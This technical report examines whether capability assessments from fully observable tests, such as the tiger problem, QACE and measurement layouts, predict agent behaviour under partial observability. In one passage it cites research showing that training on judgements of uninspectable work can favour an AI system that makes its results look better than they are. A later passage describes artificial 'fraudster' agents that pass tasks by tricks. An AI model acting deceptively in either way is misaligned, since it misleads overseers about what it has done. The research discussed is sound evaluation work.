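# Transferring capability assessments from fully observable tests to partially observable deployment

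## What the tester sees and what the deployed agent sees

A capability assessment is one or more tests from which people infer what an agent can do. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, a language model that operates software, or a person. Besides a score, testers usually want a competence model, which is a description of what the agent can do, under which conditions and how reliably. They then rely on that description in another setting, where the agent often lacks some of the relevant facts, although it had all of them during the test.

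A task is fully observable when the agent sees everything about the current state that matters for choosing well, and partially observable when its observations leave some of this uncertain. Many tests of language models are fully observable. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for training and testing such models, gives the example of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test whose prompts contain all the rules and the complete state of each problem. A model that repairs software for a customer has no such prompt. The bug may be in a file it has not opened, and the customer may not have fully described what they want.

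To say when a competence model built in fully observable tests predicts behaviour in partially observable deployment, we first need to separate two questions that the phrase "fully observable" makes easy to confuse.

### Who can see the state

Whether the tester sees the whole state is independent of whether the agent does, so there are four combinations.

| | The agent sees everything | The agent sees only part |
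|---|---|---|
| **The tester sees everything** | A teacher watches a pupil play chess | A parent who hid the Easter eggs watches a child hunt for them |
| **The tester sees only part** | A householder judges a plumber's repair by the dry wall in front of it | A driving examiner and a learner sit in the same fog |

With simulators, it is easy to confuse what the tester observes with what the agent observes. If a robot in a simulated warehouse has only a camera, its task is partially observable, even if the laboratory records every variable and can replay each run from any angle. Those records improve the scoring but do not help the robot choose its actions.

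This report is about the move from the left column to the right. A typical assessment starts in the top left cell, where both the tester and the agent can see the state. Deployment often ends in the bottom right, where the operator knows little more than the agent. Experimenters studying this move tend to work in the top right, because they need the true state to score the agent properly. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe that state as "available to the evaluator but never to the agent". The plumber's cell raises a different problem, which is how to judge work one cannot inspect. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that training an AI system on such judgements can favour one that makes its results look better than they are.

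### States, observations and beliefs

The standard vocabulary comes from operations research, and the usual reference for it in artificial intelligence is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A state describes the world at one moment, completely enough that knowing what happened earlier would not help to predict what comes next. An observation is whatever the agent receives through its senses or input. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A policy's score is the average total reward it earns, with penalties subtracted.

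A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a function $R(s,a)$ giving the expected reward. The agent always knows the current state, but it may not know which state its action will lead to. Backgammon, for example, is fully observable even though it uses dice. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ giving the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent sees $o$ instead of the state.

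How should an agent act on observations alone? Reacting to the latest one is a poor policy, since a robot that did so would behave identically in every corridor that looks the same. Acting on the most probable state is better but still loses something, because an agent that is almost sure and an agent that is barely leaning one way may name the same state and ought to behave differently. What the agent needs is a belief state: a probability for every possible state, given all its past actions and observations. Writing $b(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ before an action, the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

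$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator uses the old probabilities to give the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares that look alike except for the third, which is the goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three. It tries to go east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it hits the wall at either end, it stays put. After the first attempt, prediction alone gives a probability of one third that the robot is at the goal. But the robot does not see the goal, so the correction rules out that square and rescales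 the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still does not see the goal after a second attempt to go east, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so two observations that look uninformative are enough to locate the robot roughly. Leaving out the prediction step spoils the result in any world that changes. Chattopadhayay and Halder report making this mistake in the first published version of their algorithm.

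A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that could help it choose. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the best policy picks actions partly for their effect on the belief, which is called belief-space planning. Many agents hold no explicit probabilities, so for them the formula is only a standard of comparison.

The equivalence also shows that a fully observable test exercises an agent's policy only at the extreme points of the space of beliefs, because an agent that can see the state always assigns it a probability of one. The test doesn't show what the policy does when the agent is uncertain.

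### Three ways to lack a fact

An agent can be short of information for different reasons, and the skills that help are different too.

Sometimes the relevant part of the state is hidden, and the agent's current observation gives no information about it. The agent then has to go and look, or remember what it saw earlier. Designers can vary how much they hide. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes versions of Battleship in which the player sees only whether the last shot hit, and others in which it sees every earlier hit and miss. The enemy ships are hidden in both, but in the second kind the player doesn't have to remember the results of its earlier shots.

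With noisy sensing, the agent gets a reading of the fact it needs, but the reading is sometimes wrong. If the errors are independent, memory helps because the agent can combine several readings into a better estimate. Averaging repeated readings will not correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

Information asymmetry means that the parties to a task know different relevant facts. Asking is often the agent's easiest remedy, but it has to notice that something is missing and ask a question the other party can answer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) compares coding agents that must get the details of a job from a simulated user with the same agents given the full description at the start. The agents' productivity scores were 2.3 to 10.6 times as high with the full description.

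All of these fit into the function $O$, so the mathematics does not distinguish them, but a competence model should. An agent that repeats a measurement may never think to ask a question, and a test in which the agent can see the full state requires neither.

### The tiger problem

The smallest useful example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent may also listen, which subtracts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In the original problem, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues. Here the game ends when the agent opens a door, later rewards count in full, and the agent may listen as often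 as it likes.

A tester can easily make a fully observable version of the tiger problem by telling the agent where the tiger is. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a simulation by Shi and colleagues that added the tiger's true location to the observation.

Three agents all open the safe door at once when they can see the tiger, so each scores 10, the best possible score, in the visible version. They differ only in what they do when they cannot see it.

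The guesser never listens. It is right half the time, and its average score is

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45.$$

The one-listen agent pays for a single reading and trusts it:

$$-1 + 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -7.5.$$

The patient agent keeps listening until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door. Readings on opposite sides cancel out, so its belief depends only on the lead. Each net reading multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a lead of three gives odds of $5.67^3$, about 182 to 1. The agent is therefore right with probability 182/183, or 0.9945. To find the cost of listening, note that each reading moves the lead towards the true side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. The lead at the end is three on the true side with probability 0.9945 and three on the wrong side otherwise, an average of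 2.97 towards the truth. Reaching it takes $2.97 / 0.7 = 4.24$ readings on average. The score is

$$0.9945 \times 10 - 0.0055 \times 100 - 4.24 = 5.16.$$

No agent can do better with this information. The best policy can depend only on the lead, since the lead fixes the belief and the rest of the game looks the same from any given belief. That leaves only the choice of when to stop. The same calculation gives 3.99 for an agent that stops at a lead of two and 4.19 for one that waits for four. (In the repeated version, Kaelbling and colleagues find that two is the right lead. They discount later rewards, so time spent listening also shrinks the winnings from future rounds.)

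Chattopadhayay and Halder found something close to the one-listen agent when they ran the tiger problem on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model well behind current ones. Acting on its latest observation, the model opened a door on its first turn in all 40 games, trusting a single reading. It chose correctly 32 times, for an average score of −12. Having it keep a running summary of its beliefs in words changed nothing. When a separate program computed the exact belief state and supplied it, the model listened 1.45 times on average, chose correctly in 38 of 40 games and averaged 3.06. That improvement is uncertain, because a further 25 games with the same set-up produced 21 successes and an average of −9.23. With so few games, a handful of encounters with the tiger determines the average.

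### Splitting the gap

The observability gap is an agent's score on a task with the state visible minus its score on the same task with the state partly hidden. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for tasks whose best possible score is the same in both versions. In the tiger problem, the best possible score is 10 with the state visible and 5.16 with it partly hidden. The gap then combines the difference between those best scores with any change in how far the agent falls short of them, and the two call for different responses.

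Write $J_{\text{full}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{part}}(\pi)$ for the scores of agent $\pi$ in the two versions, and add a star for the best score any agent could reach with the information available in that version. Then

$$J_{\text{full}}(\pi) - J_{\text{part}}(\pi) = \left[J^*_{\text{full}} - J^*_{\text{part}}\right] + \left[\left(J^*_{\text{part}} - J_{\text{part}}(\pi)\right) - \left(J^*_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{full}}(\pi)\right)\right]$$

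The first bracket on the right is the unavoidable loss, which even a perfect agent would incur because the information is missing. Each term in round brackets is a shortfall, the amount by which the agent scores below the best possible with the information it has. The gap is therefore the unavoidable loss plus the change in the agent's shortfall.

The table below includes two more agents. The clumsy listener follows the patient agent's policy, but once in a hundred openings it opens the door it didn't choose. The oblivious agent opens a door at random even when the tiger is visible.

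| Agent | Tiger visible | Tiger hidden | Observability gap | Unavoidable loss | Change in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 | 5.16 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 0 |
| One-listen | 10 | −7.5 | 17.5 | 4.84 | 12.66 |
| Guesser | 10 | −45 | 55 | 4.84 | 50.16 |
| Clumsy listener | 8.9 | 4.07 | 4.83 | 4.84 | −0.01 |
| Oblivious | −45 | −45 | 0 | 4.84 | −4.84 |

The oblivious agent has the smallest gap but is useless, so a small gap is a good sign only in an agent that did well with the state visible. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean the agent is flawed, either. The patient agent has nothing wrong with it, yet it loses almost half its score when the tiger is hidden.

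The unavoidable loss depends only on the task and its sensors, so anyone who knows the listening accuracy can calculate it before choosing an agent. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the best policy would wait for a lead of four and still average about −9.8, for an unavoidable loss of 19.8. Every score in the "tiger visible" column would stay the same. Deploying a robot with a cheaper camera has the same sort of effect, and testing in full view can't detect the added loss.

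The shortfall under partial observability is harder to measure. It requires a test with the state hidden and an estimate of $J^*_{\text{part}}$, the score of an ideal policy that receives the same observations as the agent. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) calls this a fair reference. Comparing the patient agent with a policy that can see the tiger would penalize the agent 4.84 points for lacking that information. Outside small problems like this one, the ideal score usually takes too much computation to find exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

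### What it means for an assessment to transfer

People who say that a test result "carries over" may mean any of three things.

The testers may mean that the level of the score transfers, so that an agent that succeeds in 95% of tests will succeed in about 95% of real cases, or in some lower share that they can state in advance. For the patient agent, they can calculate that share by subtracting 4.84 points from the test score. The same correction would give a forecast about 50 points too high for the guesser, and the testers couldn't tell from the visible scores which of the two agents they had.

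They may mean the ranking of agents, which is all that a buyer choosing between two products needs. The ranking can stay the same even when the level of performance changes, for instance if hiding the state lowers every agent's score by the same amount. But it can also reverse. The guesser beats the clumsy listener by 10 to 8.9 when the tiger is visible, but trails it by 49 points when the tiger is hidden. A tester who picked the guesser for its flawless record would have picked the worse agent for deployment.

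Or they may mean the kind of failure to expect, which matters most to whoever designs the safeguards around a deployed agent. The clumsy listener slips with the handle at the same rate in both versions, so a tester who noticed this in the fully observable test would be right to guard against it in deployment. But an agent can't open a door too early when the tiger is visible, so that failure is missing from every agent's test record, including those of agents that will do it every time once deployed.

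An experiment with language models closely resembles the example of the three tiger agents. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had three models plan routes to a coin through 100 nine-room floor plans. Each floor plan had two versions, one listing all the connections between rooms and one listing none. Models given cautious instructions planned only over connections they had already seen, while models given assumption-making instructions guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin. With the full map, the two styles performed identically in most cases, as expected when there is nothing to assume. With the connections hidden, they still reached the coin about equally often, but the assumption-making planners attempted far more moves that the game rejected, while the cautious planners generally needed more calls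 to the model.

Whether that difference matters depends on the consequences of a rejected move, which are negligible in a text game but can be serious for a robot that walks into a wall. Huang and colleagues allowed one planning attempt with the full map and several without it, so their experiment gives little evidence about how scores compare between the two settings, but it does give evidence about the kinds of failure. One of the cautious methods, in which the model writes a formal description of the problem for a separate planning program, did worse than the others even with the full map, because the model failed to update its own location in that description. The fully observable test revealed that fault but not the tendency to treat guesses as facts.

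## Inferring what an agent can do from fully observed behaviour

Besides scoring an agent, a tester can try to infer from its behaviour which conditions its actions need, how strong its separate abilities are, or how much it knows about how its world works. Researchers have developed methods for each, all of which assume at some step that someone can see the state. How useful the resulting competence model is in deployment depends on who must see the state and for what purpose.

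### Finding out when each action works

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), a method for assessing agents whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect. Its running example is a café robot that accepts commands to pick up an item, put one down or move to another location. The user knows the names of these commands, but not when they work or exactly what they do.

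QACE describes the world with predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given state. The café robot needs five: the robot is at a certain location, its arm is empty, it has charge, a certain item is at a certain location, and the robot is holding a certain item. Someone has to supply the predicates, along with a small program for each that reads the simulator's variables and returns true or false. QACE then works out each command's preconditions, which are the predicates that must hold for it to work, and its possible effects and their probabilities. In the correct description of the command to pick up an item, the arm must be empty, the robot must have charge, and the robot and the item must both be at the named location. If all this holds, the robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability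 0.1.

For each command, QACE considers every predicate twice, once as a possible precondition and once as a possible effect. Each time it compares three candidate models: in $M_T$ the predicate must be true beforehand (or becomes true afterwards), in $M_F$ it must be false (or becomes false), and in $M_I$ it plays no part. QACE takes two of the candidates and looks for a distinguishing query, a policy that leads to a situation where their predictions differ. To find one, a planning program runs two copies of the world side by side, one under each candidate, until one candidate allows an action that the other forbids or the two copies end up in different states. The agent then carries out the policy several times in the simulator, and QACE discards a candidate if the agent's behaviour contradicts it.

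Suppose the tester wants to know whether the robot needs charge to move. $M_T$ and $M_F$ predict different outcomes when the robot has charge. The robot moves, which rules out $M_F$. $M_T$ and $M_I$ predict different outcomes when the robot has no charge. The robot stays where it is, which rules out $M_I$. Only $M_T$ remains, so charge is a precondition for moving.

The probabilities come from counting how often each effect occurred. With five predicates and five repetitions of each query, the researchers' formula gives at least 50 runs per command. With 50 runs, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which more repetitions would reduce. Verma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true probabilities if the predicates are right and the tester can tell from the resulting state which effect occurred.

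They tested QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a driver who may get a flat tyre and a controller for several lifts. The method learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and its models were then tested on problems with about twice as many. The learned probabilities almost matched the true ones for all five agents. Four of the agents could also run GLIB-G, a version of an earlier method that learns by having the agent pursue sampled goals. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that GLIB-G took to reach the accuracy at which it levelled off. This is good evidence that the models carry over to larger problems, but the state was visible throughout, so the tests give little evidence about partially observable ones.

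Verma and colleagues state that they consider only fully observable environments. The programs that evaluate the predicates work as long as the tester can see the state. But a query is a rule such as "if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, pick it up", so whoever carries it out has to know what is on the table. The command also names the table, and in a test that name comes from the true state. A robot working on its own would have to get the name from memory or from its camera.

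The assumption of full observability is older than QACE. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022) studied an agent in a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* and had to discover its capabilities before they could describe them. They recorded the agent at play, translated the recordings into terms a user would understand, and treated each change in the translated state as a candidate capability, such as defeating the monster. They then used queries to learn each capability's conditions and effects. They assumed both determinism and full observability "as a starting point", and QACE later dropped only the assumption of determinism.

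### The café robot when it is unsure where the can is

Suppose the café robot now has to work out for itself where a can is, and its belief is right 80% of the time. Picking up the can succeeds 70% of the time when it is where the robot thinks it is, and never when it isn't. The success rate is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56.$$

The other outcomes shrink in the same proportion, and a new one takes up the remaining fifth.

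| Result of one attempt | Can's location known | Belief right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot holds the can | 70% | 56% |
| Robot loses its charge | 20% | 16% |
| Nothing changes, although the can is there | 10% | 8% |
| Robot reaches for a can that isn't there | 0% | 20% |

The multiplication assumes that the cans the robot locates correctly are no easier to grip than the rest. If a can half hidden behind a menu is hard both to find and to grip, the cans the robot finds are easier to grip than average, and 56% is slightly too low.

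So a tester who knows how often the robot's belief is right can correct its score. But QACE does not measure that, and without it even the ranking of robots can be wrong. A second robot that grips successfully only 65% of the time, but knows where the can is 95% of the time, would succeed in about 62% of attempts in the café, which is more than the first robot, despite scoring lower in the test.

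Failures also call for a different response. In the test, a robot that reaches for the can and finds that nothing has changed should simply try again, since the preconditions still hold and the next attempt has a 70% chance. Now let the robot be unsure of the location, and assume that reaching for a missing can leaves everything as it was. "Nothing changed" then has a probability of 0.1 if the can is there and 1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the can is there falls from 80% to

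$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 1} = 0.29,$$

and another attempt has only a 20% chance of success. The robot should go and look elsewhere. A robot that always retries behaves perfectly in the test, and in the café it may stand at an empty table closing its gripper on air.

In a fully observable setting, a precondition such as "the item is at the location" is both a fact on which success depends and a rule that anyone can follow by checking before giving the command. If the robot can't check, success still depends on the fact, but the rule can't be followed. A designer has to replace it with a condition on the robot's evidence, such as "try only if the item is at least 60% likely to be there". The right threshold depends on how much harm a failed attempt could do. A robot that would only waste a few seconds can try at a low probability, while one that might sweep a full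 glass off the table should require a higher one.

The designer could also give the robot a command to look, which would be its most important action when the can's location is uncertain. But QACE would model the command as having no effects, because looking at a table doesn't move the can, fill the robot's hand or change any other predicate on the list.

Running QACE on a robot with a poor camera would only partly solve the problem. QACE counts a query as successful if the agent reaches its goal even once in the repeated runs, so an occasional misreading would probably leave the learned preconditions unchanged, but it would lower the estimated success rate. If misreadings occurred in a fifth of the runs, that rate would fall to about 56%, which is correct for that camera in that café. However, the tester couldn't tell from the model whether to replace the gripper or the camera. A predicate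 for "the robot believes the can is here" would separate the two causes. Evaluating it would require a program that reads the robot's beliefs, and QACE is meant for agents whose internal states are inaccessible.

### Learning from incomplete images

The tester's view may be incomplete too. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called NeSyAM. Its input is a set of recordings, each containing a series of images, the action that followed each image and a full description of the final state. From these it must infer whether each predicate is, for each action, a precondition that stays true, a precondition that becomes false, an effect that becomes true, or not involved. The images may be incomplete. If a robot's gripper is outside the picture, for example, the image doesn't show whether the robot is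 holding the block it has just picked up.

NeSyAM deals with the gaps by considering whole sequences. It estimates the initial state from the first image, samples complete histories that fit its current rules, and adjusts the rules so that the histories better match the images and the final state. A later image or the final state can therefore clarify what was unclear in an earlier image. The earlier method ROSAME-I interprets each image separately and then reconciles neighbouring interpretations, so it can do little to correct for a misleading image.

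Kikaj and colleagues compared the two methods in six simulated domains, including stacking blocks and the Towers of Hanoi. The domains contain 191 pairs of an action and a predicate. The predicate is actually involved in the action in 90 of these pairs and not in the other 101. The table gives the average number of pairs that each method classified correctly over three training runs. The figures for uninvolved predicates were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

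| Images | Involved, of 90: NeSyAM | Involved, of 90: ROSAME-I | Uninvolved, of 101: NeSyAM | Uninvolved, of 101: ROSAME-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Random regions masked | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Regions relevant to the action masked | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

Masking hardly affects NeSyAM's ability to find the real conditions and effects, but the method also reports a great many that don't exist, even when the images are complete. These errors arise because the recordings contain only successful actions. If the lights were on every time a robot picked up a block, and stayed on, the recordings fit equally well whether or not the robot needs light. A competence model with false preconditions is too pessimistic, since it rules out actions that would work. QACE would settle the question by switching off the lights and giving the command again,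 which a tester who has only recordings can't do.

The masks also leave the first image and the final description complete, which a real camera might not. They hide information only from the learning program, not from the acting agent. NeSyAM therefore helps a tester judge work that the tester could not fully inspect, but it does not show how well the agent would perform if its own view were limited.

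### Separating one ability from another

QACE and NeSyAM describe actions one at a time. A tester may be more interested in abilities that many tasks share, but most tasks require several of these at once. An agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may have forgotten where the reward was, may be unable to steer around the wall, or may lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of view. If the agent does well on other tasks that require only memory and steering, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation.

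*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a calculation called a measurement layout. For each task, the tester records the demands it makes, such as the distance to the reward. Formulas in the layout then relate the probability of success to these demands and the agent's unknown abilities. Typically, the probability rises as an ability increases relative to the matching demand. The layout multiplies the probabilities for abilities that can't compensate for each other, since steering well doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward. Bayesian inference uses these formulas to estimate a range of plausible values for each ability from the agent's successes and failures. This method needs results from only one agent, whereas the usual statistical methods of psychological testing need results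 from a population.

They first applied this to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a three-dimensional arena. From 69 simple tasks, they estimated each entrant's navigation ability, visual ability, any preference for left or right, and the amount of unexplained noise. One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded in 54% of the tasks and did worse when rewards were smaller, more distant or started behind it. Its estimated abilities were middling, with a navigation score of 2.5 out of 5.3. Sparklemotion succeeded in 36%, but its results were poorly explained by the tasks' demands, so its estimated abilities were lower and its estimated noise slightly higher.

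To test the profiles' predictions, Burden and colleagues held out a random fifth of the tasks, estimated the abilities from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They compared the forecasts with a baseline that predicted the agent's average success rate for every task. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The profiles did better than the baseline for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. For an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, the average is already a good forecast.

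The second trial concerned object permanence, and here the tests themselves hid something from the agent. It used part of O-PIAAGETS, a battery of more than 13,000 tasks in which rewards disappear behind walls or into other hiding places, together with simpler control tasks. In the layout for these tasks, the contribution of object permanence to success is

$$p_{\text{OP}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mem}} \times \sigma(\theta - kt) & \text{if something hides the reward} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

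where $\theta$ is the agent's object permanence, $k$ is the number of places where the reward could be, $t$ is the time it spends out of view, and $p_{\text{mem}}$ is the contribution of memory. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. For illustration, take an agent with perfect memory and $\theta = 6$. With three hiding places and two units of time, $p_{\text{OP}}$ is 50%. With three units of time it is about 5%.

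The second line of the formula shows why visible tasks can't replace these. If nothing ever hides the reward, the probability of each result doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the test leaves the estimate of $\theta$ unchanged, however many visible tasks it includes. A layout at least reports a wide range of uncertainty for that ability, whereas an average score wouldn't show the problem.

Nobody knows a real agent's true object permanence, so the researchers split into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results. The other inferred the agents' profiles from those results, without knowing how the first team had built them. It described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding the single weakness of an otherwise competent agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimated object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for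 the 13 whose design used only features that the layout included. The profiles also predicted results on new tasks from the battery consistently better than each agent's average did.

The second team misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no entry for the type of task, and the cup tasks were also the only object permanence tasks without platforms, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The team also missed the agents that the first team called fraudsters, which used tricks such as going to where they had last seen the reward. This trick works if the reward stays there but would fail if the reward moved on behind a screen. So even when the tests hide things, a layout can fail to distinguish two agents that differ only in how they handle hidden facts, unless the tasks vary in ways that make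 the agents perform differently.

Here, only the labelling of the tasks needs a visible state. To record how long a reward was out of view and in how many places it could have been, the tester has to know where it was all along, though the agent doesn't. Measurement layouts can therefore cover partially observable tasks as soon as a tester builds some, which is an advantage over QACE. It is unclear whether the profiles would also predict the behaviour of real agents in deployment, because the evidence on object permanence comes from artificial agents and the new tasks came from the same battery as the old ones.

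### Extracting what an agent knows about its world

QACE and measurement layouts need predicates or demands written in advance. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that needs neither. It shows that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its world works.

The world in the theorem has finitely many states, the agent sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Write $P$ for the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "reach this state, take this action, arrive in that state", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the depth, $n$. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$, which means that for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$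 times the best possible. Then a tester can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses a series of bets. In the café robot's case, the tester offers it two ways to succeed. It can beep first and then pick up a can in at most 30 of its next 50 attempts, or flash a light first and then pick one up in more than 30. A robot that knows its success rate is 70% will flash the light, because that gives it a 92% chance of winning the bet. One that thinks the rate is 50% will beep. The tester repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 30 to find where the robot switches between the two options. For a perfect agent this is 35 out of 50, which recovers the 70% rate. An agent with a failure rate above zero may choose wrongly when the two options are nearly equal, which makes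 the switching point less exact. Fifty attempts need a goal of depth 101, and with a failure rate of 10% the bound on the error is 0.068.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues found that the method's average error still fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when their agents broke the theorem's main assumption by failing completely on some goals. They also proved that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

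In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the main assumption is too strong to be useful. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and bases each choice only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some sufficiently long goal on which it does worse. They propose certifying the agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. Their error bound is the sum of a term proportional to $1/n$ and a term that depends on the failure rate. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably found a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it had to find a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

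However, to certify the transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues add that when an agent does badly, its behaviour alone can't show whether it has a wrong picture of the world or plans badly with a correct one. They too assume that the agent sees the full state.

### What the extension to hidden states proves

Richens and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what an agent would have to learn if part of the state were hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provides an answer that at first looks very encouraging. The theorem still holds when the agent receives only observations, and also when it chooses its actions partly at random. For goals with $m$ attempts, and therefore a depth of $2m+1$, the bound becomes

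$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the café robot with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, this limits the error to at most 0.113, compared with 0.068 before. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent with a higher rate could settle every bet by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

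The bound applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains why it holds. A blindfolded café robot offered the same bets would beep or flash its light, then move around the café at random, opening and closing its gripper. It would eventually make 50 attempts at a table that had a can on it, and the gripper's 70% success rate would determine how many of them worked. Seeing the room would not improve its chances, so moving at random is an optimal way to pursue these goals. Only the first decision requires intelligence, because the robot has to know which side of the bet is more likely to win.

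This result depends on the goals referring to true states. The blindfolded robot can win its bet without finding out that it has won, because the tester does the counting. Cifuentes points out that the result changes if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead. When all states look the same, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, so it can be optimal for such goals without knowing anything about its world. How much a tester could recover in less extreme cases is still an open question.

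The theorem also assumes that there is no penalty for taking longer. The robot may need weeks to reach the right table 50 times by chance, and this still counts as a full success. If each movement lowered the score, a robot that looked for the can would do better than one that wandered, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false. In deployment, there is nearly always some penalty for taking longer. Even in the tiger problem, each extra reading lowers the score by one point.

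A tester can therefore extract only knowledge of what actions do, which is the function $T$ in POMDP notation. The observation function $O$ plays no part in the proof, because a policy that ignores its observations does equally well with any sensor. A world model extracted from the café robot this way would contain its gripper's 70% success rate, but not the 80% reliability of its beliefs about where the can is.

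## What theory says about carrying a score over to hidden state

A fully observable test doesn't measure how an agent acts when it is uncertain, but a theorem might still limit how much the uncertainty can lower the agent's performance. Such theorems exist for the best possible agent and for agents that handle uncertainty in a specified way. They don't apply when we know only an agent's test score.

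### An upper limit but no lower one

An agent that sees the state can always pretend that it doesn't. It can use the probabilities in the observation function $O$ to generate an observation at random, and then follow any policy designed for partial observability. Every score that is possible with the state hidden is therefore also possible with the state visible, so for any agent $\pi$

$$J_{\text{part}}(\pi) \le J^*_{\text{part}} \le J^*_{\text{full}}.$$

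Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, prove the second inequality by working backwards from the last step. An agent that has only a belief must pick one action for all the states it considers possible, while an agent that sees the state can pick the best action for each. The average of the best results is never lower than the best average result. (In the tiger problem, if the agent has to open a door at once, these are 10 and −45.)

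The limit holds only if the actions, the rewards and the behaviour of the world are the same in both versions. A designer can use it to rule out unreachable targets. If the café robot's gripper works on the first attempt 70% of the time when the robot knows where the can is, no camera will raise that rate to 90%.

The gap between the best scores under full and partial observability depends on what the agent can observe. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, put an agent on a random square of a three-by-three grid and have it find its way to the bottom right corner. When it can see where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. With sensors on only the two squares above the goal, it can match this average by going down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. If the two sensors are on the middle and right squares of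 the top row instead, the best possible average is 2.75 steps.

None of this limits how far a particular agent's score will drop in deployment, as the guesser in the tiger problem showed. An agent may also score higher in deployment than on the test. For example, one that handles a long description of a whole building poorly might do better with a description of one room.

### When the state is almost certain

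To get a lower limit, we have to make an assumption about how the agent acts when it is uncertain. Song and colleagues start with a state-based policy, which gives an action for each state. At every step, the agent draws a state at random from its true belief and takes the policy's action for that state. A café robot that is 80% sure the can is on the table would reach for the table 80% of the time and for the counter otherwise.

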